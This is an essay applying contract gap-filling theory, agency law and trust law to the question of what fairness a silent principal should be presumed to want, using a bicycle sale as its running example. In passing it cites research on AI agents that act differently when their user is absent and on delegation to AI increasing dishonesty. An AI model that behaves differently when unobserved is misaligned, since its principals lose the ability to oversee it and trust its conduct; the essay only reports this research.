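# What an agent should assume about its principal's fairness when nothing has been said

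## What must an agent guess when its principal says nothing about fairness?

An agent is a person or system that acts for someone else, called the principal. Lawyers, trustees and brokers are agents, and so is software that shops or bargains for its user. Their choices usually affect a third party, meaning anyone other than the agent and the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), which applies the law of agency to software, describes the agent as a go-between for the principal and, for example, a seller. Principals generally say what they want done, but they often don't say how much the third party's interests should count, so the agent has to presume something about that before it can act.

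Suppose a principal has asked an agent to sell a bicycle and is now out of reach. The agent knows that the principal would accept £100 and that the buyer will agree to any price up to £200. A sale at price *p* leaves the principal *p* − 100 better off and the buyer 200 − *p* better off, so between those prices the gains always add up to £100, and the price only determines how they are divided. People already build and test similar cases. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents haggle over a bicycle, among other things, with the user sometimes present and sometimes absent.

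Price makes a good test because efficiency doesn't determine it. The bicycle sale creates the same £100 of gain at £110 as at £190. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, counts the contract price among the purely distributive gaps, where no single term is best for the parties jointly. With a delivery date, one option might suit both sides better than the rest, and the agent could look for it without asking whose interests matter more.

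### Three presumptions and the prices they give

A default rule applies unless the people concerned say otherwise. The agent in the example needs a default about its principal's fairness, and there are three serious candidates.

Under the self-interest default, the agent presumes that the principal wants as much as the law and basic honesty allow. The price is £200.

Under the typical-person default, the agent assumes that its principal is about as fair as people in general. A fairness preference is how much a person is willing to give up, or to make others give up, to affect how gains are divided. Economists usually treat it as one kind of social preference, for which Fehr and Charness (2024) give a simple two-person formula in *Social Preferences*. Someone who is ahead of the other person values an outcome at (1 − β) times their own gain plus β times the other's gain. Someone who is behind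 uses the weight α instead of β.

In the bicycle sale, the principal is ahead of the buyer at any price above £150. Each extra pound on the price then adds 1 − β to the principal's valuation and takes away β, a net change of 1 − 2β. A principal whose β is below one half therefore wants £200, even though they may sincerely care about the buyer. At β = 0.3, for example, they would pay a pound to bring the buyer three, but not to bring the buyer one. A principal whose β is above one half wants the price to come down to £150, and no further as long as α is below one half. Fehr and Charness report that most people have some concern for others, but that alone does not determine which price the principal wants.

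The formula also implies that almost nobody positively wants £170 or £180. Figures like those come from averaging over people. In the dictator game, an experiment in which one person alone decides how to split money with another, people give away around 20% on average. Giving away 20% of the gain on the bicycle would put the price at £180. But the average would also be £180 if three in five people wanted £200 and two in five wanted £150, even though none of them would choose £180. The experiment also differs from the sale because the experimenter gives the dictator the money, while the principal already owned the bicycle. So far, the typical-person default can only place the price between about £150 and £200.

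Under the most-ethical default, by contrast, the agent takes the morally best available option until the principal says otherwise, so the price depends on what one thinks ethics requires. If it requires an equal division of the gain, the price is £150. If money should go where it does the most good, the agent has to find out who is poorer, and the price could be £100 for a hard-up buyer or £200 for a hard-up principal. If any price honestly and freely agreed is just, £200 and £120 are both acceptable. If a seller should charge what such bicycles ordinarily sell for, the agent needs to know the market price, which the example does not give. If an agent's first moral duty is loyalty, the price may again be £200, but not because the agent presumes the principal is selfish. In *Democratic Defaults*, Stone (2026) finds considerable moral uncertainty about what justice between contracting parties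 demands and concludes that the parties usually have wide latitude to settle such matters themselves; in the bicycle sale, the principal has not used that latitude.

### Wishes, defaults and fixed limits

People easily confuse three questions: what the principal probably wants, what the agent should do while it is unsure, and what the agent must not do, regardless of what the principal wants.

What the principal wants is a fact about one person, and the agent can look for evidence of it, such as how they priced the last thing they sold, whether they know the buyer, and what they said when they handed over the keys to the shed. American agency law gives such evidence a formal role. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces Section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law. Under this section, an agent has authority to do whatever the principal's words and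 conduct designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. An agent told to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's behalf. That case is easy because the package can't arrive without petrol. The price of the bicycle is harder, since a sale at £120 completes the errand just as a sale at £190 does. Knowing whether the principal wanted to raise money or clear out the shed would help, but that is a good part of what the agent is trying to guess.

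An agent's guess about what its principal wants informs what it should do while unsure, but does not settle it. An agent that thinks it slightly more likely than not that the principal wants £200 might still have reason to act on the other possibility, if wrongly assuming £200 would do more harm or be harder to undo than the opposite mistake. Contract lawyers have long separated working out what people wanted from deciding what to do when that is unclear. Speidel (1982), in *Restatement Second*, describes what an American court should do when a contract lacks an essential term. The court first interprets what the parties said and did, to see whether they had agreed on the point. If they had not, the court supplies a term, and the official commentary directs it to apply community standards of fairness and policy rather than guess what these parties would have agreed to if they had thought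 of it. Other approaches set the default at what most people in that position would choose (a majoritarian default) or at something a party would dislike, so that the party has a reason to speak up (a penalty default). People who agree about what the parties want could still disagree about which approach to use.

An agent may not do some things even if its principal tells it to. It may not tell the buyer that somebody else has offered £195 when nobody has. That is fraud, and the prohibition is an immutable rule, which applies whatever the people concerned say. A principal's instructions can displace a default but not a fixed limit like this one. If the principal rings from the airport and says "split it evenly with them", the self-interest default no longer applies, but if the principal says "invent another bidder", the agent is still prohibited from doing so.

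For the agent, the £100 floor also works like a fixed limit. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for people, lists the rule against going below the principal's current limit alongside the rule against making false factual claims. But the principal can lower the floor with a single message, while nothing they say can permit the agent to make false claims.

All three candidate defaults operate inside the fixed limits, so even the self-interest default does not permit cheating. An agent seeking a high price may decline to say what the principal would accept, but it may not falsely claim that the principal will take nothing under £190. In the bicycle example, the buyer agrees to any price up to £200, so honesty alone leaves the whole range open and the default has to settle which price the agent should seek.

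### Why principals stay silent

Sometimes the principal did not foresee the case. They expected offers of about £110 and never pictured a buyer who would pay £200. The agent then can't infer anything about what they want from their silence, and they may not have formed a view yet.

The principal may also have roughly foreseen the question but found it too much trouble to spell out an answer. Full instructions for selling a bicycle would cover the student, the dealer, the neighbour and the collector who has wanted that model for years, and few people would write a separate policy for each. A principal who says nothing for this reason probably thought the sums were small or trusted the agent to get close enough.

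A principal may also say nothing because they think the answer is obvious. They then have a definite wish, but the agent can infer it only if it finds the same things obvious. Two sellers can leave identical instructions, one assuming that an agent will get the best price it can and the other that nobody would press a neighbour for an extra £50.

Finally, some principals prefer not to say what they want. Effort and lack of foresight cannot explain every omission, since commercial contracts often leave out the consequences of a breach, which anyone could foresee and describe in a line. Where fairness is concerned, a principal who would like the £200 may stay silent to avoid being the one who asked for it. In three laboratory experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient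 or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing, and the researchers suggest that people may delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. These experiments tested hiring an agent rather than staying silent with one, so they are better evidence that the motive exists than that principals act on it by staying silent. More recent experiments come closer to testing silence, though they concern dishonesty rather than sharing. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that the more ambiguous the means of instructing a machine, the greater the temptation to cheat.

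These reasons call for different responses from the agent. If the principal left fairness out only to save typing, the agent can ask a short question and get a short answer. If the principal was avoiding the subject, they hoped not to be asked, and their answer may be more polite than what they really want. A principal may also be reluctant to admit to being generous, like a seller who would gladly let the bicycle go for £150 but does not want a hard-headed broker to think them soft. The agent usually cannot tell from the instructions alone which reason applies.

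### What would make one default better than another

An obvious way to judge a default is by how well it fits what principals want, but "fit" has to be defined first. In the invented population from earlier, three in five want £200 and two in five want £150. A default of £200 has the smallest average error, at £20, compared with £24 for a default of £180 and £30 for a default of £150. But if one error of £50 is worse than two of £25, and the errors are squared to reflect that, £180 does best, although nobody wants exactly that amount. If the proportions were reversed, £150 would have the smallest average error. Choosing a default therefore requires both data on people's preferences and a view on which errors matter.

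Defaults also affect third parties. In the example, every pound that a default moves away from the principal goes to the buyer. Someone who counts the two equally and knows nothing about their needs has no reason to prefer one price to another, but might still care that the buyer had no part in choosing the agent or its presumptions. Outside the example, a buyer can also walk away from a hard bargain, leaving both sides with nothing. The effects grow with scale, since a presumption in software that sells ten thousand bicycles shifts money between ten thousand pairs of people.

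The three defaults also differ in how easily a principal can correct them after the sale. Before the sale, a principal can override any of them with a few words, but will only write those words if they have some idea what the agent would do otherwise. After the sale, a principal who receives £200 and thinks it too much can send £50 back if they can find the buyer, whereas a principal who receives £150 has no claim to the other £50. Either principal would first have to notice the problem, which is hard because they see only the price, and £150 looks much the same whether the buyer's limit was £155 or £200.

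The remaining criterion is how easily the principal can check on the agent. If the buyer would have paid £200 and the agent sells at £160, an agent whose task is to get the most it can must explain the missing £40. If its task is to be about as fair as people usually are, £160 is acceptable, but so is nearly any other price, and the principal will struggle to tell a fair-minded agent from a lazy one or a friend of the buyer. A precise rule, such as always splitting the known gain equally, would make a fairer default checkable too, but whoever writes that rule has already decided what fairness requires. Any such check also depends on knowing what the buyer would have paid, and the agent may be the only one who can tell the principal that.

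## How does contract law fill a gap the parties left open?

Judges have long faced a version of the silent principal's problem. When two firms leave something out of a contract and later quarrel about it, a judge has to decide what the missing term is. Much of the modern theory of how to do this comes from *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989), which takes an economic approach.

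The rules of contract are either defaults, which the parties can change, or immutable. In American sales law, a merchant's implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose is a default, so the seller can disclaim it, but the duty to perform in good faith is immutable.

Ayres and Gertner observed that scholars broadly agreed on two grounds for making a rule immutable: to protect people inside the contract, such as a child who signs away their savings, and to protect people outside it. For example, two companies might both profit from an agreement to keep prices high, but courts will not enforce it because their customers would pay for it. Scholars agreed much less about how to choose a default.

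### What the parties would have wanted

The usual answer was that a judge should supply whatever term the parties would have wanted if they had discussed the matter. Ayres and Gertner thought this too simple, partly because it could mean two different things. Suppose a florist buys a van and the contract has no delivery date. The judge could work out what this florist and this dealer would have agreed, given that the florist needed the van for Mother's Day, which would be a tailored default. Or the judge could apply an untailored, majoritarian default, the delivery time that most van buyers and dealers choose. The tailored term fits better if the judge gets it right, but that takes evidence and argument, and the parties can't look up the answer beforehand.

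The term most parties want is also not always the best untailored default. Imagine 100 pairs of contracting parties, of whom 60 want term A and 40 want term B. Whichever term is the default, the pairs who want the other one will either pay to write it in or accept the default, whichever costs them less. If *n* pairs want the other term, and each pair's cost is *c* to write it in or *L* to accept the default, then the default's total cost is *n* × min(*c*, *L*).

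Suppose the wrong term would cost any pair £50. The 60 pairs that want A have lawyers on the payroll and can add a clause for £2, while the 40 that want B would have to hire a lawyer for £30. If A is the default, the 40 pay £30 each, for a total of £1,200. If B is the default, the 60 pay £2 each, for a total of £120. B is therefore the much cheaper default, even though most pairs want A.

The majority's term can also be the worse default when opting out costs every pair the same. If a new clause costs £20, and the wrong term costs each majority pair £5 and each minority pair £15, no pair will write a clause. Default A, the majority's term, then costs the 40 minority pairs 40 × £15 = £600, while default B costs the 60 majority pairs 60 × £5 = £300.

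A perfect survey of what principals want would therefore not be enough to choose an agent's default. The choice would also depend on how hard each kind of principal finds it to tell the agent what they want, and the difficulty need not be financial. Some people would find it easier to write "be nice to the buyer" than "get every penny out of them", and others the reverse.

### Rules that give people a reason to speak

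People also leave gaps on purpose. One party may know something that would increase the total gain if both knew it, but keep quiet because disclosing it would reduce their own share. A judge who then supplies the term both would have wanted rewards that silence. Ayres and Gertner proposed a penalty default instead, which is a term the informed party would not want and so has reason to avoid by disclosing what they know.

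Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. The crankshaft of a mill in Gloucester broke, and the owners sent it by carrier to engineers in Greenwich as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, the mill stood idle longer as a result, and the owners sued for their lost profits. The court held that the carrier did not owe the lost profits, because they were not the ordinary result of a late shaft and the owners had not made their special circumstances known.

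An invented example shows why such a rule might be useful. Ten millers each send a shaft by the same carrier, and each shaft has a one-in-ten chance of arriving late. A delay costs nine of the millers £10 each, but it costs the tenth £200 because he has no spare. If the carrier must pay every loss in full and can't tell the millers apart, it expects to pay £29 in total and adds £2.90 to each bill. For £5 it could send the tenth shaft by special messenger, which would almost eliminate the risk of delay and save an expected loss of £20. But the tenth miller has no reason to mention the missing spare, since doing so would raise his charge from £2.90 to £5.

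If the carrier instead owes only the ordinary £10 unless someone has told it about a larger loss, the standard charge falls to £1. If the tenth miller keeps quiet, that miller bears the other £19 of expected loss alone. Paying £5 for the messenger is now cheaper, so the miller tells the carrier about the larger loss and the shaft arrives on time.

That rule puts pressure on the party who knows more, but American sales law also has one that puts pressure on both parties. If a contract for goods has no price, a court can supply a reasonable one, but if it has no quantity, the court will generally refuse to enforce it. Refusal in effect sets the quantity at zero, which the parties can hardly have wanted. Ayres and Gertner explained the rule by pointing out that two parties can write down a number in seconds, whereas a court would have to reconstruct it from evidence at public expense.

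### Do penalty defaults exist?

Seventeen years later, Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, called the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine". His claim is hard to refute with cases, because a rule's effects rarely show why courts adopted it. In the example of the ten millers, limited liability suits nine of them, so a judge could have chosen it simply to give most people what they want.

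Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, had already criticized *Hadley* on different grounds, objecting that the penalty account treats the damage from a broken contract as certain when it is a matter of chance. In the example, the tenth miller knows exactly what a delay would cost. A real miller may know only that it could be expensive, so it is less clear what there is to disclose or who is holding anything back.

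Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, answered that penalty defaults do exist and that there should be some. The reply appeared in a Florida State University Law Review symposium, where the economist Eric Maskin considered whether penalty defaults have a sound theoretical rationale. Ayres read Maskin as saying that they are inefficient.

The most persuasive example came later, from insurance. When a policy is ambiguous, courts often choose the reading that is worse for the drafter. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, argues that this rule is a genuine penalty default, since many judges openly treat it as a punishment meant to make insurers write more clearly. She also thinks it works badly, because policyholders are hard to inform even with good drafting, and an insurer can ignore the penalty as long as its competitors face the same one and customers pay for it through their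 premiums.

At least one penalty default probably exists, but it doesn't show the idea working well. A penalty default is useful only if the party it penalizes notices the penalty and can avoid it by speaking, and the other party can understand what they are told. A principal who never learns what the agent presumed would not notice the penalty.

### Promises, consent and silence

Craswell (1989), in *Contract Law, Default Rules, and the Philosophy of Promising*, argued that the morality of promising does not determine how to fill gaps in a contract. He was responding to the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who had tried to derive contract law from that morality. Suppose someone promises to deliver a piano on Friday, and there is a flood on Thursday night. A principle of keeping one's word requires the promisor to do what they promised, but the dispute is over whether they promised to deliver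 in any weather or only if the roads were open. The principle is consistent with either answer. Individual freedom doesn't settle the question either, because it requires only that people be free to change the default, whatever it is, so choosing the default requires some other value.

Craswell thought some moral theories could help in choosing default rules. Someone who believes that promises bind because keeping them is efficient, for example, has a reason to prefer efficient defaults. He criticized theories built on fidelity and freedom for not giving a reason to prefer one default over another, and an agent's loyalty seems to have the same limitation. An agent can be perfectly loyal to a principal who wants £200 for the bicycle or to one who wants £150, but it can't work out from its loyalty which of them it is working for.

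Craswell also criticized Randy Barnett's consent theory of contract, and Barnett replied in *The Sound of Silence* (1992) that silence can be a form of consent. People who know the default rule and could easily replace it consent to it by leaving it in place. Most people have never looked up the law, and for them Barnett wanted defaults to match ordinary expectations, so that a court would supply roughly what they thought they were agreeing to. If one side makes such contracts every day, that side can be expected to say so when it wants something unusual.

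Stone, writing about consent-based theories in general, doubts that consent can justify the terms a court supplies. If the parties know what a court would supply and can change it at no cost, there was hardly a gap to fill. If they don't know, it is hard to see how they agreed to it. If they know but find a change too expensive, they have accepted a package of terms they may dislike and savings on legal fees. A judge who enforces that package is relying on what is good for the parties as well as on what they agreed to.

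A person who hands over a bicycle to be sold usually doesn't know what the agent will presume about fairness, so their silence is weak evidence that they agree to any particular presumption. Barnett's appeal to ordinary expectations is more convincing. It would have the agent do what someone who had never thought about the matter would expect an agent to do. But people might expect an agent to bargain harder than they would themselves, so this approach still requires evidence about what people expect of agents as well as how fair people are.

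### Gaps that only divide the gains

Most of the theory so far concerns terms that can make a deal better or worse overall. Ben-Shahar addresses gaps like the price of the bicycle, which affect only who gets what. Economists had assumed that rational parties would agree on whichever terms created the most value and then use the price to divide it. That assumption gives a judge no way to fill in a missing price.

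In *Oglebay Norton v Armco*, an American case about a long-term contract to ship iron ore, the parties' pricing formula had stopped working. The court found that anything from $5.00 to $7.44 a ton would be reasonable. It set a price in the middle of that range and ordered the two chief executives to meet and mediate the future price.

Ben-Shahar proposes a more systematic method, in which the judge supplies the price the parties would probably have reached given their bargaining power. A carmaker with many eager suppliers could have dictated the price of spare parts, so if the contract leaves that price open, the judge should choose one that favours the carmaker. If the two sides were evenly matched, the judge should choose a price near the middle.

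He concedes that bargaining power is a poor measure of what anyone deserves. But he argues that a more generous default would be futile, because a strong party would write the harsher term into the contract and both sides would bear the cost of drafting it. The weaker side might also be humiliated by hearing the term spelt out.

Filling a gap with the term the stronger party would have chosen supports the self-interest default only if that party wants the best price it can get. Bargaining power determines whose wish prevails, but we still need to know what that person wishes. Ben-Shahar gives the example of a parent who tells a child to mow the lawn. If it is unclear whether this includes the back yard, the child should do what the parent meant, because the parent could have dictated the details. The child still has to work out what the parent meant. Similarly, a seller whose buyer will agree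 to anything up to £200 can insist on £200, but may have chosen to settle for £150, in which case the method should produce £150. Ben-Shahar can mostly ignore such sellers because he assumes that each side wants the price as favourable to itself as possible. An agent can't rely on that assumption, because it is unsure whether its principal wants this.

He also warns judges about strong parties who leave a gap on purpose. A firm may avoid raising a term because it knows the other side would refuse, which suggests that it lacked the power to get that term. If the judge then supplies the term, the firm benefits from having stayed silent. Principals who keep quiet because they would be embarrassed to ask for the full £200 are in a similar position, although their own conscience or reputation stops them rather than the buyer's resistance. An agent that always presumes self-interest will pursue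 the full £200 for them without their having to ask.

### Who knows enough to write a default?

Any of these methods needs somebody who knows what suits the parties. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, think that the bodies that draft America's uniform commercial laws don't have this knowledge and can't get it. In their example, a buyer of wheat, which is perishable, needs to report defects sooner than a buyer of machinery. A good default deadline would therefore have to differ between the two, and across thousands of other trades. The drafters could not collect so much local knowledge or write so many rules.

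They wrote standards instead, such as giving notice within a "reasonable" time. A rule fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard leaves a court to judge their conduct afterwards. Schwartz and Scott argue that commercial parties dislike loose standards and contract out of them where they can. Parties could easily have written the word "reasonable" themselves, and giving a judge so much discretion makes disputes more expensive. A default is worth supplying only if many parties would prefer it to the alternatives, which Schwartz and Scott call the acceptability constraint. A few old judge-made rules meet this test because they work in almost any trade, such as the rule that damages equal the difference between the contract price and the market price.

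"Be about as fair as people usually are" is a loose standard of this kind. It applies to bicycles, flats and wages alike because it leaves open what fairness requires in each case. Schwartz and Scott find, however, that businesses accept some standards when more specific terms surround them. A franchise contract may list dozens of precise duties and then add that the franchisee must use "best efforts", and a court can use the list to work out what those efforts were meant to achieve. Detailed instructions could help an agent in the same way. A seller who has written that the bicycle should go to someone who will ride it, and that students may pay in instalments, has given the agent some idea of how to treat a student who offers £120.

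It is unclear how far Schwartz and Scott's doubts apply to agents. They limit their argument to contracts between businesses. The drafters they discuss were also writing rules for a whole economy, whereas an agent may have known its principal for years. Ignorance of local detail is a strong objection to applying one presumption to every principal, but a weaker objection to a default that an agent tailors to a principal it knows.

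Stone answers the problem of variety differently. She thinks the purpose of a default is to give the parties a fair and neutral starting point for settling what justice between them requires, and for that a judge only needs to know what is typical. If a default had to maximise the parties' gains, a judge who knew little about them would often get it wrong. A typical term gives the parties useful information without prejudging what is peculiar to their relationship, and it is tolerable if they never agree. When a sale contract leaves out the price, for instance, the market price will usually do, provided the market is competitive. If one side dominates the market, the market price may already favour that side, and Stone thinks courts should be more careful.

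Stone thinks courts should sometimes leave the gap unfilled. In *Varney v Ditmars*, decided in New York in 1916, an employer had promised an architect $5 more a week and "a fair share" of the year's profits. They had never agreed on what a fair share was, and the court refused to decide for them, though it left the architect free to claim the value of work already done. Stone agrees with that outcome unless the employer was vague on purpose. A judge who picked a percentage would have imposed a personal view of fairness on two people entitled to form their own.

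The New York court could send the parties away to finish their agreement. An agent has fewer options when the buyer is at the door and the principal is on a flight. If the agent doesn't fill the gap, the sale may not happen, which the principal might not have wanted either.

### Where the comparison with contract breaks down

In nearly all of these cases, the people who stood to gain or lose from a default were parties to the contract. Each could have raised the matter before signing, and a party that disliked a term could have asked for a better price in return. This is partly why economists felt they could set aside questions of distribution. An agent and its principal could also have discussed fairness, but any unfairness usually falls on someone else.

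The buyer of the bicycle had no say in the agent's instructions, but they are a party to the sale and can haggle or walk away. Other third parties can do neither. Suppose a principal asks an agent to let a flat, and the agent must choose between a quiet tenant and a drummer who will pay £20 a month more. The downstairs neighbour would pay £50 a month to avoid the drumming, but will never see the lease and doesn't know that anyone is choosing.

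A judge who supplies what the parties would have wanted considers both sides of the dispute, but an agent that does what it and its principal would have agreed leaves out the neighbour. A majoritarian default based on what most landlords want leaves out every neighbour, and so does the acceptability constraint, because only the parties' preferences count towards it. The landlord and drummer can both be better off while the landlord, drummer and neighbour together are £30 a month worse off. Even if the landlord's silence counts as agreement, the neighbour's does not, because nobody has asked the neighbour anything.

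Stone's argument depends on this point more than the others do. She holds that two people have the authority to settle what is just between them because the matter does not affect anyone else's rights. That condition may not hold for the neighbour. It probably holds for the bicycle, since the buyer has a right not to be deceived but hardly a right to pay less than they are willing to. But Stone also requires the parties to a morally valid agreement to try in good faith to find terms that are just to both of them, and an agent whose only aim is £200 is not obviously doing that on its principal's behalf.

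Ayres and Gertner regard harm to people outside a contract as a reason for an immutable rule rather than a default. A default would protect the neighbour only weakly, because the protection would end once the landlord objected. The neighbour can't make use of a penalty default either, because they can't opt out of anything. Any pressure to speak therefore has to fall on the principal, which is one way to understand the most-ethical default.

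A default can be made harder to displace without becoming an immutable rule. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) studies "altering rules", which determine what people must do to replace a default. He argues that lawmakers should sometimes make opting out harder than necessary and should consider, among other things, the harm it may do to others. An agent could similarly presume that the landlord would choose the quiet tenant, and drop that presumption only if an instruction shows that the landlord had the neighbour in mind. "Get the best rent you can" would not be enough, because a landlord could easily write that without thinking about the neighbour.

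## What does the law tell agents and trustees to presume about a silent principal?

Contract law mostly concerns two parties who have both left something open. The law of agents, attorneys and trustees is closer to the bicycle sale, because one person handles another's property and has to work out what the owner would want. In some cases, the outcome depends on how generous the owner would have been.

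### What an agent may believe about its principal

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, included in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent in American law has actual authority for an act if it reasonably believes, from the principal's words and conduct, that the principal wishes it to act that way. This holds even if the principal privately wants something else. Under section 2.02, as reproduced by Open Casebook, an agent that knows what the principal meant by an instruction may act on that meaning, however unusual. If it doesn't know, it must read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally for the principal.

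Suppose the seller of the bicycle asks for "a sensible price". An agent who has helped at this seller's car-boot sales for years may know that the seller calls a price sensible when it pleases both sides. The first step then supports a price near £150. A broker who met the seller this morning can rely only on the second step, and section 2.02 does not specify how fair a reasonable person would assume a stranger to be.

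Other sections of the Restatement favour the principal's gain. Section 8.01 requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, and section 8.05 forbids it to use the principal's property for its own purposes or those of a third party. An agent that sold the bicycle for £150 only because it liked the idea of splitting the gain would come close to breaking that rule. The principal can consent to such a sale, but section 8.06 requires the agent first to act in good faith and disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgment, including here the buyer's willingness to pay £200.

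Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement as its reporter, treats loyalty as part of interpreting instructions. In her view, an agent may not exploit a loosely worded instruction and should read it the way the agent has reason to think the principal would want. The agent may therefore choose a low price because it suits the principal, but not because a quick sale suits the agent.

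The official commentary on section 2.02 also lists acts that a reasonable agent should assume it has no authority to do unless the principal has been more specific. These include crimes and torts, acts such as gifts that offer the principal no prospect of economic advantage, and lawful acts with serious legal consequences of their own. In *Yazedjian v ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a lawyer engaged for tax and estate planning signed a hospital admission form that contained an arbitration agreement, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

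An instruction such as "give the bicycle to the student next door" overrides the presumption against gifts. Crimes fall under the fixed limits described earlier, so section 8.09 requires the agent to follow only lawful instructions. A sale at £150 falls between a gift and a hard bargain, because the principal still receives £50 more than they would have accepted. The presumption against gifts suggests that the agent needs some evidence before giving value away, but it doesn't determine the price.

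### Gifts under a power of attorney

A power of attorney is a document that authorises someone to manage another person's affairs, often in case of illness. Many American states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which bars the agent from making gifts unless the document expressly allows it. Section 217 covers documents that allow gifts but give no details.

The Utah Legislature's *Gifts* (2024), one state's version of that section, requires an agent to follow the principal's objectives if the agent actually knows them. Otherwise, the agent may make a gift only if it determines that the gift is consistent with the principal's best interest. Relevant factors include the principal's property, foreseeable needs, taxes, eligibility for public benefits and personal history of making gifts. Unless the document provides otherwise, the agent may not give any one recipient more in a year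 than the annual federal gift tax exclusion, or twice that amount if the principal's spouse agrees to share the gift.

The history of gifts is an odd factor to include in that list, because sending each grandchild $5,000 every Christmas for ten years is better evidence of what someone wants than of what is good for them. Maine's legislators seem to have noticed this problem. Under the Maine Legislature's *Gifts*, an agent who does not know the principal's objectives considers the same factors but asks what is consistent with those objectives, not with the principal's best interest. The wording looks circular, though one can read it as telling the agent to infer the objectives from indirect evidence.

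The New Hampshire General Court's *Gifts* keeps the best-interest test and expands the evidence for and against a gift. The first factors listed are evidence of the principal's intent, their past gifts and their estate plan, followed by whether the gift could leave them short of money while they are ineligible for Medicaid, the public health programme for people of limited means, or push them into a nursing home too early.

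Suppose a widow has paid her nephew's rent for years and now needs expensive care herself. An agent in Maine would ask whether she would have kept paying. An agent in New Hampshire would also have to check whether the payments might prevent her from staying at home. None of the three statutes ranks its factors, so two careful agents could still reach different answers.

The New York Court of Appeals considered a much larger gift in *Estate of Ferrara* (2006, reproduced on Casemine). George Ferrara, a retired stockbroker in Florida, left everything to the Salvation Army in a will he made in June 1999. He went into hospital that December, and in January his nephew Dominick brought him to New York. Ten days later, Ferrara signed a power of attorney with a typed addition allowing unlimited gifts to Dominick and Dominick's father. Ferrara died less than three weeks after signing it. By then, Dominick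 had transferred about $820,000 to himself.

Dominick testified that his uncle had repeatedly said he wanted him to have everything. The only other person who had heard him say so was Dominick's wife. Two lower courts accepted the transfers, the first reasoning that an express power to make such gifts put the burden of proof on the Salvation Army. The Court of Appeals reversed. New York's statute at the time required gifts to serve the principal's best interest, and the court held that this requirement still applied when extra wording enlarged the agent's power to make gifts. It read "best interest" as covering gifts that carried out the principal's financial, estate or tax plans, and found that giving nearly everything to the agent did not qualify, especially when a recent will conflicted with the transfers.

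In *Ferrara*, the best-interest test protected George Ferrara's plan to give away everything he owned against a nephew who claimed to be carrying out a different gift. The case is therefore not an example of a legal presumption of self-interest. The court concluded that the legislature never meant the power to make gifts to replace a will.

### Trustees who invest for other people

A pension trustee acts for thousands of people and will never meet most of them. The leading English case on what to presume about them, *Cowan v Scargill and Others* (1984), arose when the trustees appointed by the miners' union refused to let the mineworkers' pension fund invest abroad. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, found that these trustees were trying to carry out union policy.

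Megarry reasoned that trustees must obey the law and, within it, put the beneficiaries' interests first. If a trust exists to provide money, those interests are normally financial. The trustees must therefore seek the best return for the risk and set aside their own objections to investing in tobacco, arms or South Africa. But he accepted that beneficiaries might want a benefit other than money, even at some financial cost. For example, beneficiaries who were all adults and strictly condemned alcohol and tobacco might not think themselves better off with larger returns from those industries. He expected such cases to be very rare, and placed a heavy burden of proof on anyone who claimed that the beneficiaries would prefer less money.

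An older case about trustees is closer to the bicycle sale. In *Buttle v Saunders* (1950), trustees had agreed to sell some property but were not yet bound by an enforceable contract when a better offer arrived. The court held that they had to consider and explore the better offer. An owner selling their own bicycle could shake hands at £150 and then refuse an offer of £200 because they felt they should keep their word, but these trustees could not make that choice with other people's property. In *Re Wyvern Developments* (1974), a judge took a similar view of an official receiver, who deals with an insolvent company's assets for its creditors, and said that such a person "cannot make moral gestures".

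In *Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries* (2014), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, said that pension trustees may act on ethical concerns unrelated to returns on two conditions. They need good grounds for believing that the members feel the same way, and acting on the concern must not put the fund at risk of a significant loss. A members' vote might provide such grounds, but the trustees' own conviction would not. If avoiding tobacco would probably cost a £100 million fund £20,000 a year, the trustees could presumably go ahead with their members' support. If it would cost £2 million a year, they probably could not, however strongly the members felt.

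The Commission's test is therefore easier to meet than Megarry's example in that members don't have to be unanimous or especially strict, but harder in that their ethics count only when following them costs little money. In terms of the fairness preferences described earlier, the test lets trustees treat members who care a lot about others as if they cared only a little.

Charities are different because making money is not their purpose. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two charities that worked on environmental protection and the relief of poverty wanted to exclude many investments that they thought conflicted with those aims. The High Court approved the policy. It held that charity trustees may accept a lower return to avoid such a conflict if they have weighed the likely cost. But they should be wary of excluding investments on purely moral grounds, since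 a charity's supporters may legitimately disagree about these. For both pension funds and charities, the starting presumption depends on the trust's purpose, so a judge doesn't have to decide how selfish the beneficiaries are.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions planned guidance for pension trustees on, among other things, how far they may consider members' views while still serving members' best interests, according to LexisNexis' *DWP sets out scope of forthcoming fiduciary duty guidance for pension trustees*. An amendment published before a House of Lords debate in March 2026 would have required ministers to issue guidance and trustees to have regard to it, according to the pensions consultancy LCP. The Lords rejected the provision, as Linklaters' *Pension Schemes Act 2026* reports, and the Act became law in April without it. The law firm CMS nevertheless understood that a working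 group would still draft the guidance. Without the amendment, trustees still rely on the cases and the Law Commission's account of them.

### Gifts for someone who can no longer decide

A court acting for one person can investigate that person's wishes far more closely than pension trustees can investigate their members'. When someone loses the capacity to manage their affairs, judges in several countries can make gifts, and even a will, on their behalf. Croucher (2009), in *'An Interventionist, Paternalistic Jurisdiction'?*, traces this power to *Ex parte Whitbread*, an 1816 English case about the estate of Hinde, whom the law classed as a lunatic.

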